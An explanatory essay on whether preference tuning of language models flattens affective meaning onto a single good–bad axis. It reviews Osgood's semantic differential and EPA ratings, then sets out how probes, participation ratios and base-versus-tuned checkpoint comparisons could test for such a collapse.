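# Whether preference tuning collapses affective meaning onto a single good-bad axis

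## What is affective meaning, and what would it mean to lose part of it?

Affective meaning is the feeling a word carries, as distinct from what it refers to. *Thrifty* and *stingy* can refer to the same reluctance to spend money, but *thrifty* is a compliment and *stingy* is an insult. Psychologists have measured affective meaning since the 1950s, mainly with the semantic differential, in which people rate words on scales between opposite adjectives such as kind and cruel. The ratings usually reduce to three dimensions: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (lively–still), abbreviated EPA.

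Language models pick up affective meaning from the text they learn to predict. Most models the public uses then go through preference tuning, which trains them further on judgments of which of two or more answers is better. Because "better" is itself a good–bad judgment, preference tuning might leave a model with a good–bad axis and little else. *Murderer* and *coward* would then both come out as bad, and the difference in strength between them would fade. Checking this requires knowing how the three dimensions look in people, because people's own ratings lean heavily towards evaluation.

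### How the semantic differential works

Heise (2010), in *Surveying Cultures*, traces the method to the psychologist Charles Osgood, who came to it through synesthesia, in which one sense triggers sensations in another. In the experiments that interested Osgood, people who heard classical music largely agreed on the moods and colours that went with it, and they agreed even more when they matched colours to mood adjectives without music. In Osgood's own studies of stereotypes, people judged social concepts on adjective scales that differ in meaning, yet fair–unfair, kind–cruel, valuable–worthless and even high–low all correlated at .90 or better. With that much overlap, a few dimensions might capture most of what dozens of scales measure.

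In this procedure, a rater sees a word, such as *lady*, and a line with *rough* at one end and *smooth* at the other, and marks one of seven positions, which researchers can code from −3 to +3. The rater repeats this with many other scales and words. Even the raw ratings show how words differ. Osgood's subjects rated *burning* and *eager* as equally active, but they rated *burning* as hot and slightly bad, and *eager* as quite good and neither hot nor cold.

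One person's rating is noisy. In a 1969 review, Heise attributed two-fifths of the variance in ratings of a given concept to random error. Researchers therefore usually average over raters to get one mean rating for each word on each scale. They then correlate the scales across words. If the words people rate as kind are also the ones they rate as honest, the two scales correlate highly.

Factor analysis is the last step. It looks for a small number of hidden variables that would reproduce the correlations. With three factors, the model is

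$$x_{ws} \approx \lambda_{s1} f_{w1} + \lambda_{s2} f_{w2} + \lambda_{s3} f_{w3}$$

where $x_{ws}$ is the standardised rating of word $w$ on scale $s$, the $f$ terms are the word's positions on the three factors, and the $\lambda$ terms, called loadings, give the weight of each factor in that scale. The mathematics does not name the factors. Researchers do that by looking at which scales load on them. In American English, nice–awful has a loading of .94 on one factor and .15 or less on the other two, which makes it a nearly pure measure of evaluation. Powerful–powerless loads .68 on potency, and fast–slow loads .61 on activity.

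Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum published the first large results in 1957, in *The Measurement of Meaning*. In their most elaborate analysis, 100 undergraduates rated 20 concepts on 76 scales taken from *Roget's Thesaurus*. The first three factors were evaluation, potency and activity, in that order. The team also extracted further factors, but those changed from one analysis to the next. They illustrated why one dimension is not enough with the words *hero* and *pacifist*, since raters might judge both equally good but the hero strong and the pacifist weak.

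Reviewers were harsh. The linguist Uriel Weinreich objected that the scales measured only the capacity of words to produce emotional reactions, not their meaning. Osgood largely conceded the point in 1962 and began to call the subject affective meaning. The narrower term fits, since an EPA profile of *doctor* contains nothing about medicine.

Other reviewers suspected that the three factors were peculiar to English and that earlier cross-cultural studies had carried them into other languages by translating English scales. Osgood responded with a project in which each community built its own scales. The researchers translated only a list of 100 everyday nouns. In each place, 100 teenage schoolboys supplied an adjective for every noun, giving 10,000 adjectives with many repeats. Local speakers provided opposites, and the researchers ended up with 50 scales per community, which another 200 boys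 used to rate the same nouns. Osgood, William May and Murray Miron then combined the ratings from 21 communities into one table, with a row for each of the 100 nouns and a column for each of the 1,050 scales, and factored it. The three leading factors were again evaluation, potency and activity, and scales from every community contributed to each of them. Evaluation was the most widely shared. Some communities' potency scales had rather low loadings, and activity loadings were lower on average. The evidence for a universal structure is strong for a study of this kind, though it comes only from boys aged 14 to 18, mostly in cities.

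### What a good–bad axis cannot tell apart

Later researchers replaced the 50 scales with three. In Heise's software, the evaluation scale runs from *bad, awful* to *good, nice*, the potency scale from *powerless, little* to *powerful, big*, and the activity scale from *slow, quiet, lifeless* to *fast, noisy, lively*. Scores run from −4.3 to +4.3, with "slightly" at 1, "quite" at 2 and "extremely" at 3. A word's average scores on the three scales are its EPA profile, and a list of profiles is an EPA dictionary. *Mean Affective Ratings of 929 Identities, 814 Behaviors, and 660 Modifiers* (Smith-Lovin, Robinson and colleagues, 2016), one of the larger American dictionaries, draws on 1,742 raters.

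The table below gives five published profiles. Women in Ontario rated the two bad acts in the 1980s, and their ratings appear in *EPA dictionary data*, the documentation for actdata, a software package that gathers 40 dictionaries. The profiles for *tutor* and *student* come from *Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Dialogues using Affect Control Theory* (2020), and the profile for *politician* comes from *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (2019).

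| Word | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| abuse (someone) | −3.03 | 1.21 | 1.88 |
| abandon (someone) | −2.84 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| tutor | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| student | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| politician | −0.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Abusing and abandoning someone differ by only 0.19 on evaluation, a scale more than eight points long, but by 1.15 on potency. The tutor and the student have the same evaluation score, but the student is livelier and the tutor is stronger. A reader who saw only the evaluation scores would miss these differences in potency and liveliness, and would not know that the politician is stronger than the tutor despite being less likeable.

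The ratings from all Ontario raters together show an even clearer contrast. The act of abandoning someone scores (−2.74, 0.01, 0.74). The adjective for the person abandoned, evidently *abandoned* although the package's printout cuts the word short, scores (−2.68, −1.40, −0.59). The evaluations differ by only 0.06, while the potencies differ by 1.41. Here, the difference between doing a bad thing and suffering it lies almost entirely outside the good–bad axis. *Villains, Victims, and Heroes in Character Theory and Affect Control Theory*, by Bergstrand and Jasper, applies EPA profiles to the stock characters of public stories, where a hero and a sympathetic victim may likewise be equally good but differ in strength.

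The exact numbers depend on the raters. *Affect Control Processes* (2013) gives *student* as (1.8, 0.7, 1.2) and *professor* as (1.7, 1.8, 0.5), which shifts the student by a few tenths but keeps the pattern of a livelier student and a stronger teacher. Some shifts are much larger. In a Moroccan dictionary from 2015, *abuse* scores (−2.62, −1.96, 1.13), which is bad and weak, whereas the women of Ontario rated it bad and strong. Perhaps Moroccan raters regard an abuser as a weak person, or perhaps the translated word has a different range of meaning. A model's rating of abuse as weak would therefore look badly wrong against the Ontario ratings but about right against the Moroccan ones.

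### Valence, arousal and dominance

Emotion researchers use a scheme similar to EPA called VAD, which stands for valence (pleasant–unpleasant), arousal (excited–calm) and dominance (in control–powerless). Valence roughly corresponds to evaluation, arousal to activity and dominance to potency, and *Affect Control Processes* labels the axes "Evaluation/valence, Potency/control, and Activity/arousal". Before either scheme, Wilhelm Wundt, the nineteenth-century founder of experimental psychology, sorted feelings by pleasure, excitement and strain, and Osgood acknowledged the likeness. Like the hero and the pacifist, anger and fear need more than one axis to tell them apart. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly aroused, but they differ in dominance.

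Dominance matches potency only loosely. Researchers often measure VAD with Peter Lang's Self-Assessment Manikin, a set of cartoon figures that run from smiling to frowning for pleasure, from wide-eyed to sleepy for arousal, and from large to tiny for dominance. In a comparison on 21 pictures, the manikin's pleasure and arousal ratings agreed closely with semantic differential ratings, but its dominance ratings correlated mainly with pleasure. Heise suspects that the large and tiny figures suggest pride and shame. Raters also attend to different things in the two methods, since the manikin depicts a person with a feeling and a potency scale describes the thing itself. For example, a lion is powerful, but few people would feel in control when facing one.

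If the same holds for words, ratings from a model that perfectly reproduced human dominance ratings would be more closely tied to the good–bad axis than ratings from a model that perfectly reproduced human potency ratings. A careless researcher could mistake that difference for damage from training.

### Evaluation comes first in people too

Osgood and his colleagues reported that evaluation accounted for half to three-quarters of the variance their factors could extract. Potency typically accounted for about half as much as evaluation, and activity for about as much as potency or a little less. Evaluation therefore explains the most variance in people, so finding the same in a model does not by itself show a collapse.

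The dimensions are also less separate in people's ratings than in the three-column profiles. Alive–dead is one of the four scales that Osgood's team recommended for activity in American English, but it loads almost as heavily on evaluation (.52) as on activity (.55). When Heise factored respondents instead of scales, evaluation ratings formed a single factor, but potency and activity ratings each showed a second one, because some respondents rated a concept's strength or liveliness by how good they thought it was. Groups also agree less about potency and activity than about evaluation. Ratings from the 1970s by white Americans and Germans correlate at .83 for evaluation, .66 for potency and .58 for activity; for Black and white Americans the figures are .65, .38 and .03. If a model matches human ratings better on evaluation than on activity, the reason may only be that people agree less about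 activity.

The choice of words also affects how closely the three ratings seem to move together. In the six entries containing "friend" that actdata prints from a 2017 Indian dictionary, they rise and fall nearly together, for example: best friend (2.84, 2.50, 2.08), friend (2.54, 2.16, 2.42), boyfriend (1.33, 1.03, 0.73), ex-girlfriend (0.21, 0.04, −0.05). This doesn't show that the raters had only one dimension of feeling. A list built from pairs like *hero* and *pacifist* would make the ratings look independent.

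Collapse therefore means that the dimensions are more strongly correlated in the model than in people's ratings of the same words. Preference tuning is responsible only if they are also more strongly correlated than they were in the same model before that tuning. Statistics such as effective dimensionality, which estimates how many directions carry a substantial share of the variance, measure these differences.

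### How training works, and what is inside a model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train a base model only on this task, using a very large body of text. A base model can continue an insult as fluently as a news report, and it may well follow a question with more questions.

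Supervised fine-tuning makes a base model more like an assistant. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training the model on them. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of examples to imitate, with no comparison between better and worse answers.

Preference tuning adds comparisons, in which people or other AI systems pick the best of two or more answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a single score. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and instead adjusts the language model directly,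 raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the model as the reference point. In both methods, the training signal for an answer is how much better or worse it is than another.

A tuned model is one that has had instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers), preference tuning or both. Many released models have had both, so a difference between a base model and its tuned version could come from instruction tuning alone.

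Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model holds a list of numbers for it, often several thousand long. These lists are the internal activations. They are useful here because they depend on context, as affective meaning does. Mostafavi, Porter and Robinson (2022) point out in *Using Context-Dependent Embedding to Derive Fundamental Sentiments and Expand the Scope* that *judge* has a very different EPA profile as a person and as an act. Older word embeddings cannot reflect this difference because they assign each word one fixed list of numbers.

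A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a property. To find the direction for potency, a researcher might average the activations for *strong*, *mighty* and *powerful*, average those for *weak*, *feeble* and *powerless*, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is called a semantic axis, and a new word's position along it gives an estimate of that word's strength. If the potency axis pointed almost the same way as the evaluation axis, the model would have trouble representing something as both strong and bad, at least along those axes.

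Researchers fit a probe's direction to human ratings. They take activations $h$ for words with known potency ratings, choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ approximates the ratings, and then test the formula on words left out of the fitting. If it predicts those words' ratings well, the activations contain potency information in a form that a simple formula can extract, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

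The same idea works on word embeddings. Mostafavi and colleagues describe earlier work that used regression to predict EPA profiles from Word2Vec, a set of 300-number embeddings that a small network learned from a corpus of about 100 billion words. That approach and two related ones predicted evaluation well, but potency and activity noticeably less well. Word2Vec had no preference training, so one might expect weak potency probes in a tuned model even if tuning had no effect. They are evidence about tuning only when compared with the same probes in the base model.

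### Three different claims

The claim that preference tuning collapses affective meaning could be about a model's internal representations, its ratings, or its writing. Representational collapse means that the model's internal activations lose distinctions in potency and activity. Rating collapse means that the model's evaluation ratings predict its potency and activity ratings much more closely than people's evaluation ratings predict theirs. Output narrowing means that the model's writing has a reduced range of affect, whatever the model still represents internally.

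The women in Ontario found the acts *abuse* and *abandon* about equally bad but not equally strong. Someone could test a tuned model on both.

Suppose a potency probe places *abuse* well above *abandon*, and the model writes convincingly different scenes about a violent father and an absent one. But when asked to rate the strength of each act from 1 to 9, it answers 2 both times, because training has made it likely to give a low number to any question about something terrible. This is rating collapse with the other two faculties intact. A researcher who saw only the ratings would wrongly conclude that the model had lost the distinction.

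Now suppose that the probe and the ratings both match people, but the model writes both scenes in the same soft, regretful tone, with each father "making choices that hurt his family". This is output narrowing alone, because the model can distinguish the two acts but its usual style hides the difference. The difference might reappear with a prompt for a harsher tone.

Representational collapse is harder to get without the other two, since the model produces both ratings and prose from its activations. If the difference in strength disappeared from the activations in every layer and every context, no later computation could restore it. But the loss might be more limited. The activations for the bare words *abuse* and *abandon* might no longer differ in potency at the layer the researcher probes, while the model's weights still store the fact that abuse involves force. A question about strength,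 or a scene that calls for violence, could then bring that fact back into the activations in time to shape the output. A researcher whose probe fails on isolated words would need to repeat it on activations recorded while the model answers such a question before concluding that the distinction is gone.

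## How could a collapse onto the good-bad axis be measured?

Every measure of collapse starts from a table with one row per word and one column per scale. The human table contains average ratings. A model's table contains either the ratings it produces when prompted or the words' positions along semantic axes in its activations. If the model has collapsed, its columns for strength and liveliness mostly repeat its column for goodness. This repetition can be measured in several ways, and a model can appear collapsed by one measure but not by another.

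### Placing a word on an axis

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built axes for 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from ten antonym pairs each. To get a vector for a word, they put it into four short prompts, averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, and averaged the four results. The axis $\mathbf{a}$ is the mean difference between the positive and the negative word over the ten pairs:

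$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left(\mathbf{v}_j^{+} - \mathbf{v}_j^{-}\right)$$

Any two antonyms differ in more than the intended property, and averaging over ten pairs partly cancels those extra differences. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used nearly the same method on the fixed word vectors that enter a model's first layer. They scaled each difference to length one before averaging, so that no pair could dominate. A word's score, from −1 to 1, was the cosine of the angle between its vector and the axis.

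In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, *strong* minus *weak* might be (1, 3) and *mighty* minus *feeble* might be (−1, 3). The average is (0, 3), so the potency axis points along the second number. If *kind* minus *cruel* is (4, 0), the evaluation axis points along the first. If *abuse* is at (−3, 2) and *abandon* is at (−3, 0), the two acts have the same evaluation score but differ by 2 on potency, much as they did for the women in Ontario.

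Suppose tuning changes the two potency differences to (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which points the same way as the evaluation axis. Both acts now score −3 on both axes, so the axes no longer show their difference in strength. If the acts themselves are still at (−3, 2) and (−3, 0), the second number still separates them, and a probe fitted to human potency ratings could detect that difference. Antonym axes depend on how the model arranges words like *strong* and *weak*, so a researcher who used only those axes could report a loss that a probe would not confirm.

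### How much of the variance lies on one component

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the words in the table vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ of the table's covariance or correlation matrix. The simplest measure of collapse is the first component's share of the total variance, $\lambda_1 / \sum_k \lambda_k$.

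Effective dimensionality uses all the eigenvalues. The usual formula is the participation ratio:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Effective dimensionality equals 1 when all the variance lies in one direction and $n$ when the variance is spread evenly over $n$ directions. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, contrasts it with rank, which counts every direction with any variance. A ten-dimensional space can have an effective dimensionality close to two if two directions carry nearly all the variance.

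Suppose that evaluation, potency and activity each have variance 1 and that every pair correlates at $r$. The eigenvalues are $1+2r$, $1-r$ and $1-r$. The first component accounts for $(1+2r)/3$ of the variance, and the participation ratio is $3/(1+2r^2)$. The last column below gives the share of variance in potency that evaluation does not predict, which is $1-r^2$.

| Correlation $r$ | First component's share | Participation ratio | Potency variance independent of evaluation |
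|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 3.00 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 2.78 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.00 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 1.32 | 36% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0% |

If the correlations between a model's affective scales rose from 0.2 to 0.8 during tuning, the model would lose about half of its effective dimensions. But more than a third of the variance in potency would still be independent of evaluation, which may be enough to distinguish *abuse* from *abandon*.

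A researcher also has to check which scales load on the first component, because neither that component's share of the variance nor the participation ratio shows which dimensions have merged. If potency and activity correlate at 0.8 and evaluation is independent of both, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance and the participation ratio is 2.10. Both values are the same if evaluation and potency correlate at 0.8 and activity is independent, but only this second case is a move towards the good–bad axis.

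Standardising the columns hides another kind of loss, in which dimensions shrink but stay independent. Take a model whose potency and activity ratings are unrelated to evaluation and to each other, but have only a fifth of its spread. Before standardising, the first component holds 93% of the variance and the participation ratio is 1.16. After standardising, the ratio is 3, the same as if all three dimensions had equal spread. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, had two models answer 15 attitude questions in the role of 14,000 real survey respondents. The participation ratio, computed from the correlations between questions, was 9.67 for the people, 5.03 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.31 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Gemini's answers kept 87% of the human variance and GPT-5-mini's only 62%, yet GPT-5-mini's had slightly more dimensions, which shows that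 spread and dimensionality can diverge. The questions concerned topics like trust and immigration, not the feel of words, but a test of affective meaning also needs to report the spread of each dimension separately.

The mix of scales also affects the size of the first component. Twenty scales for goodness and two for strength will produce a large first component in any rater. With Kozlowski and Boutyline's 32 scales, each component would hold 1/32 of the variance, or 3.1%, if the axes were all at right angles, so 3.1% is the floor for comparison. The number of words limits the participation ratio, which can never exceed 39 for a table of 40 words, however many numbers each activation contains. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ratio is highly biased in small samples and offers a corrected estimator.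 Comparing two training stages on the same words and scales removes most of this problem, though not all of it if one stage is noisier.

### Angles between axes, and the match with people

Correlations between columns depend on the whole word list, as the Indian ratings of different kinds of friend showed, but the only words that affect the cosine between two semantic axes are the antonyms that define them. A cosine of 1 means that the axes are parallel, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, the size of the larger Llama model that Kozlowski and Boutyline used, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, positive or negative, so even 0.2 is far from chance. It isn't evidence of damage, though, because people's ratings on different scales also correlate. It is more useful to compare the model's cosine for a pair of scales with the human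 correlation for the same pair. Cosines also can't show whether the words themselves have merged. In the toy example, the words stayed distinct even though the axes merged.

Canonical correlation analysis compares whole subspaces. Human ratings reduce to roughly three components, and a researcher can reduce the model's axes to three as well. But if the model's second component blends human potency and activity, as it might, matching components one by one would make the two sets look more different than they are. Canonical correlation analysis instead finds the weighted sum of the human components and the weighted sum of the model's components that correlate most highly, then the next best pair, and then a third. Three high correlations mean that the two subspaces nearly coincide. Kozlowski and Boutyline needed this step because only the good–bad component lined up closely before it.

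The method can miss a collapse because it rescales everything, so a potency direction that has shrunk to a hundredth of its former size can still correlate almost perfectly with human potency if there is little noise. It also looks for the best possible match, so with only 32 scales, it will probably find some correlation even between unrelated subspaces. Repeating the analysis with the scale labels shuffled shows how much correlation to expect by chance.

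### Predicting potency and activity with evaluation held fixed

The most direct measure is whether a model distinguishes strength among equally good things. To test the model's internal representations, a researcher predicts each word's human potency rating from its human evaluation rating, then fits a probe to the remainder, the part of potency that evaluation does not explain. If the probe works on new words, the activations carry information about strength beyond what evaluation ratings predict. The same steps apply to activity.

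The prediction from evaluation should allow for a curve. Imbir (2014), in *Affective norms for 1,586 polish words (ANPW)*, found the same boomerang shape that earlier studies had found in other languages, in which arousal tends to be high for very pleasant and very unpleasant words and lower in between. A straight line fitted to a symmetrical curve like this would be flat, so the correlation would be near zero even though evaluation predicted arousal rather well. Adding the square of the evaluation rating as a predictor fixes most of this problem.

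For ratings, the researcher predicts the model's potency scores from its own evaluation scores and compares the share of variance explained, $R^2$, with the $R^2$ for people rating the same words. A much higher $R^2$ in the model counts as rating collapse. A low $R^2$ doesn't by itself show that the model's potency ratings are meaningful, because a model that answered every potency question at random would have an $R^2$ near zero. For that, the part of the model's potency ratings that evaluation leaves unexplained should also correlate with the corresponding part of people's ratings.

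*VIBE* (2026), a benchmark of how models describe entities, uses a rougher measure that requires no assumption about the curve. It groups outputs with similar scores on a single scale and measures how much arousal and dominance still vary within each group. Some of that variation may be noise, so this measure needs the same check against human ratings.

Prediction with evaluation held fixed is the most direct of these measures, so a test of representational collapse should rely mainly on it. The first component's share and the participation ratio are good summaries of how much the representations have changed, and cosines and canonical correlations help explain what changed.

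### A before-and-after test

Comparing a model before and after preference tuning requires intermediate checkpoints, which many developers don't publish. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares base and tuned Llama models on forecasting, but attributes its results to "post-training" as a whole, because Meta's releases combine RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and format optimisation.

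OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is better suited. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate base, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and final checkpoints for OLMo 2 in sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and similar chains for OLMo 3. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints tests the effect of preference tuning, while comparing the base and SFT checkpoints shows the effect of imitation. The last stage of OLMo 2, after DPO, shows the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, and has little to do with anyone's preferences.

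It is also necessary to check that the tuned model descends from the base model it is compared with. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation that uses 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, notes that InternLM2 has two releases that could be mistaken for the base model. The fine-tuned version descends from only one of them, and the other had extra pretraining. Base models are also trained in stages. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a middle phase of training raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's maths score from 23.5 to 59.8. Comparing a tuned model with a checkpoint from before that phase would mix the phase's effects with those of tuning.

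Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, come closest to the right design, although they studied only valence and asked whether it affects a model's choices. They ran the same transcripts through the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of OLMo 2 32B, once with a valence direction from the final model and once with a direction rebuilt at each checkpoint.

A researcher could extend this to all three dimensions. The human ratings could come from the survey behind Kozlowski and Boutyline's study, in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on many scales, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. The researcher would add pairs like *hero* and *pacifist* to make the dimensions less correlated in the word list itself. They would then run all four checkpoints on the same sentences containing these words and record activations at every layer. At each checkpoint,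 they would fit new probes for evaluation, potency and activity, and also apply the base model's probes unchanged. Finally, they would have each checkpoint rate the same words in the same plain-text format.

The test also needs control axes unrelated to affect. If DPO slightly degraded everything the model represents, potency probes would get worse along with all the others. Berg and Kaiser built directions for indoor–outdoor, large–small and fast–slow as controls for valence. Only indoor–outdoor would work here, because size is part of the potency scale and speed is part of the activity scale. Scales such as wet–dry might also work if human ratings confirm that they are unrelated to all three dimensions.

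If preference tuning caused representational collapse, the refitted probes would get worse at predicting potency and activity between SFT and DPO, with evaluation held fixed. This decline would appear at every layer and in every kind of sentence, while the evaluation and indoor–outdoor probes stayed as accurate as before. The same pattern would have to appear in a second model family. If the refitted probes did just as well after DPO as before, the strong form of the claim would be wrong for that model, regardless of its ratings and prose.

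Even this leaves one ambiguity, because the DPO stage introduces new text as well as a new objective. For this reason, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, avoided using public base–tuned pairs and trained their own versions of Llama 3.1 8B from the same starting point, with data constructed in the same way. A similar approach here would be to train two copies of the SFT checkpoint, one with DPO on pairs of answers and the other to imitate only the preferred answers. If potency faded only in the DPO copy, the likely cause would be the comparison between better and worse answers.

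### What could produce a false result

Training can rotate a direction without erasing it. If the potency direction rotated by 60 degrees, the base model's probe would pick up only half of the signal, while a refitted probe would recover all of it. The design therefore uses both probes. If only the base model's probe fails, the axis has rotated. If the refitted probe fails too, the information is probably gone, at least in a form a linear probe can read. Wang and colleagues measure the rotation with projector overlap, the average squared cosine of the angles between the old and new subspaces, which would be 0.25 for a single direction rotated by 60 degrees. Low overlap shows only that the subspace has moved, so they also calculate how well the old subspace still separates the examples of interest, relative to the new one.

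Chat formatting complicates comparisons between tuned and base models, because tuned models are trained with special markers around each turn of a conversation and base models do not reliably follow such templates. *Is Capability a Liability?* therefore has both kinds of model continue a plain series of numbers. The choice of text used to extract emotion directions can also change the measured difference, as Jeong (2026) shows in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*. He extracted directions for 20 emotions either from stories the models wrote or from fixed passages they read, then calculated the average cosine between emotions, where a higher value means the model separates them less well. For Llama 3.2 3B, the tuned model's average cosine was 0.19 lower than the base model's with self-written stories, but only 0.07 lower with fixed passages.

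If a model is tested on text it wrote itself, narrower output could also be mistaken for representational collapse. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two models each write a set of emotional stories, then had both models read both sets. The match between the models' second component and human arousal ratings reached 0.45 with one set, but never exceeded 0.21 in either model with the other. If preference tuning makes a model's stories blander, an arousal axis built from those stories may look weak even when the model's representation of arousal hasn't changed.

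Ratings also pose problems because models favour a few values. In *VIBE*, 43% of arousal scores and 31% of dominance scores were exactly 0.5, with further clusters at 0, 0.8 and 1. Clusters, especially at the ends of a scale, can hide distinctions the model makes. One remedy is to record the probability of each possible answer, not just the answer the model prints. But probabilities can also hide differences near 0 and 1. For example, when the log-odds of "strong" over "weak" rise from 5 to 6, the probability of "strong" rises only from 99.3% to 99.8%. Kozlowski and Boutyline encountered this problem with a small Qwen model, in which many effects looked close to zero as probabilities but not on the logit scale.

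Unreliable human ratings can distort the comparison. In *LitArc-Bench* (2026), in which readers rated segments of literary texts, the median reliability of the average rating was 0.53 for valence, 0.35 for dominance and 0.26 for arousal. A predictor's expected correlation with an average rating can't exceed the square root of that rating's reliability, so the ceilings are about 0.73 for valence, 0.59 for dominance and 0.51 for arousal. *Emotion Representation Mapping for Automatic Lexicon Construction (Mostly) Performs on Human Level* (2018) suggests a benchmark for a probe's scores, namely how closely two random groups of ten raters would agree.

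Noise also makes people look more multidimensional than they are. If valence and dominance truly correlated at 0.8, the reliabilities in *LitArc-Bench* would reduce the observed correlation to $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.53 \times 0.35}$, or about 0.34. A model with the same underlying structure but almost no randomness in its answers would show nearly the full 0.8 and seem to have collapsed. Suchecki and Florès treat noise as separate from dimensionality, but it affects their comparison too. If each survey answer had a reliability of 0.7, correcting for it would lower the human participation ratio from 9.67 to about 7.1, which is still above both models' ratios. At a reliability of roughly 0.53, the human ratio would equal Gemini's.

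The choice of human norms matters even when they are reliable, because the correlations between valence, arousal and dominance vary from one set to another. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert collected ratings of 13,915 English words, and *Is More Always Better for Verbs?* reports that valence and dominance were so closely related in these ratings that dominance may not be a separate dimension. According to *The Madrid Affective Database for Spanish (MADS)*, the relation between dominance and arousal is positive in some studies, negative in others and U-shaped in others. In the large English lexicon that *Ousiometrics* (2021) analyses, valence and arousal correlate negatively, while dominance correlates positively with both. A model's correlations therefore have to be compared with those from human ratings of the same words on the same scales, and ratings on a powerful–powerless scale are safer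 to use than dominance ratings.

Results also vary by layer. In Google's Gemma 4 E4B, van der Ben and colleagues found that the first component matched human valence ratings at up to 0.83 in the first half of the network, then lost most of that match within a few layers. The emotions' overall arrangement changed little, so valence had probably moved to other components. Jeong found that emotions were most clearly separated about halfway through a small model, where the average cosine between them was 0.36, compared with above 0.9 near both ends. If tuning slightly shifts the best layer for measuring potency, a comparison at one fixed layer will show a loss. Plotting every layer at every checkpoint avoids this problem.

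High cosines can also be unrelated to emotion. In Gemma 3 1B, Jeong found an average cosine of 0.99 between neutral factual sentences, because nearly all activations in that model point the same way. Subtracting one antonym from another removes most of this shared component from a semantic axis, but cosines between individual words still include it, so they need to be compared with a neutral baseline.

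Some researchers remove shared structure more aggressively by whitening, which rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened their models' word vectors, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. People do tend to see kind things as soft and strong things as big, and whitening discards those associations along with the artefacts. It would do more harm in a before-and-after test, because whitening each checkpoint separately would give potency as much variance after tuning as before, even if tuning had shrunk it almost to nothing.

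## Why might training on preferences favour a single axis?

The main reason to expect a collapse is the form of the training data. A rater's choice between two answers may depend on how warm, forceful or lively each one is, but the label records only which answer the rater chose, and all later training uses that label.

### From a verdict to a score

Suppose a tenant asks a model what to do about a landlord who won't fix the heating. One answer is mild and sympathetic, and the other bluntly tells the tenant to send a written demand today. If an annotator picks the blunt answer, the label doesn't show whether they chose it for its force, its urgency or its practical content. This remains unclear even when the criterion is stated. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable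 to a third.

Developers usually convert the labels into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. To train a reward model, developers adjust it to minimise

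$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_l$ is the rejected answer, and the average runs over all the comparisons in the data. The loss falls as chosen answers score further above rejected ones.

A single score cannot represent every pattern of choices based on several qualities. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their mathematical survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note that preferences can be circular when different attributes decide different comparisons. If someone prefers answer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its force, and C to A for its brevity, giving each answer one score cannot reproduce all three choices.

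Preference tuning also averages out disagreement between people. If half the annotators prefer the blunt answer and half prefer the mild one by the same margin, the two answers get equal scores, as if nobody cared about bluntness. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying such groups requires rankings of at least three answers. In semantic differential ratings, groups agree most about evaluation and least about activity. If tastes in answers follow the same pattern, averaging would cancel much of the signal about liveliness and keep most of the signal about goodness.

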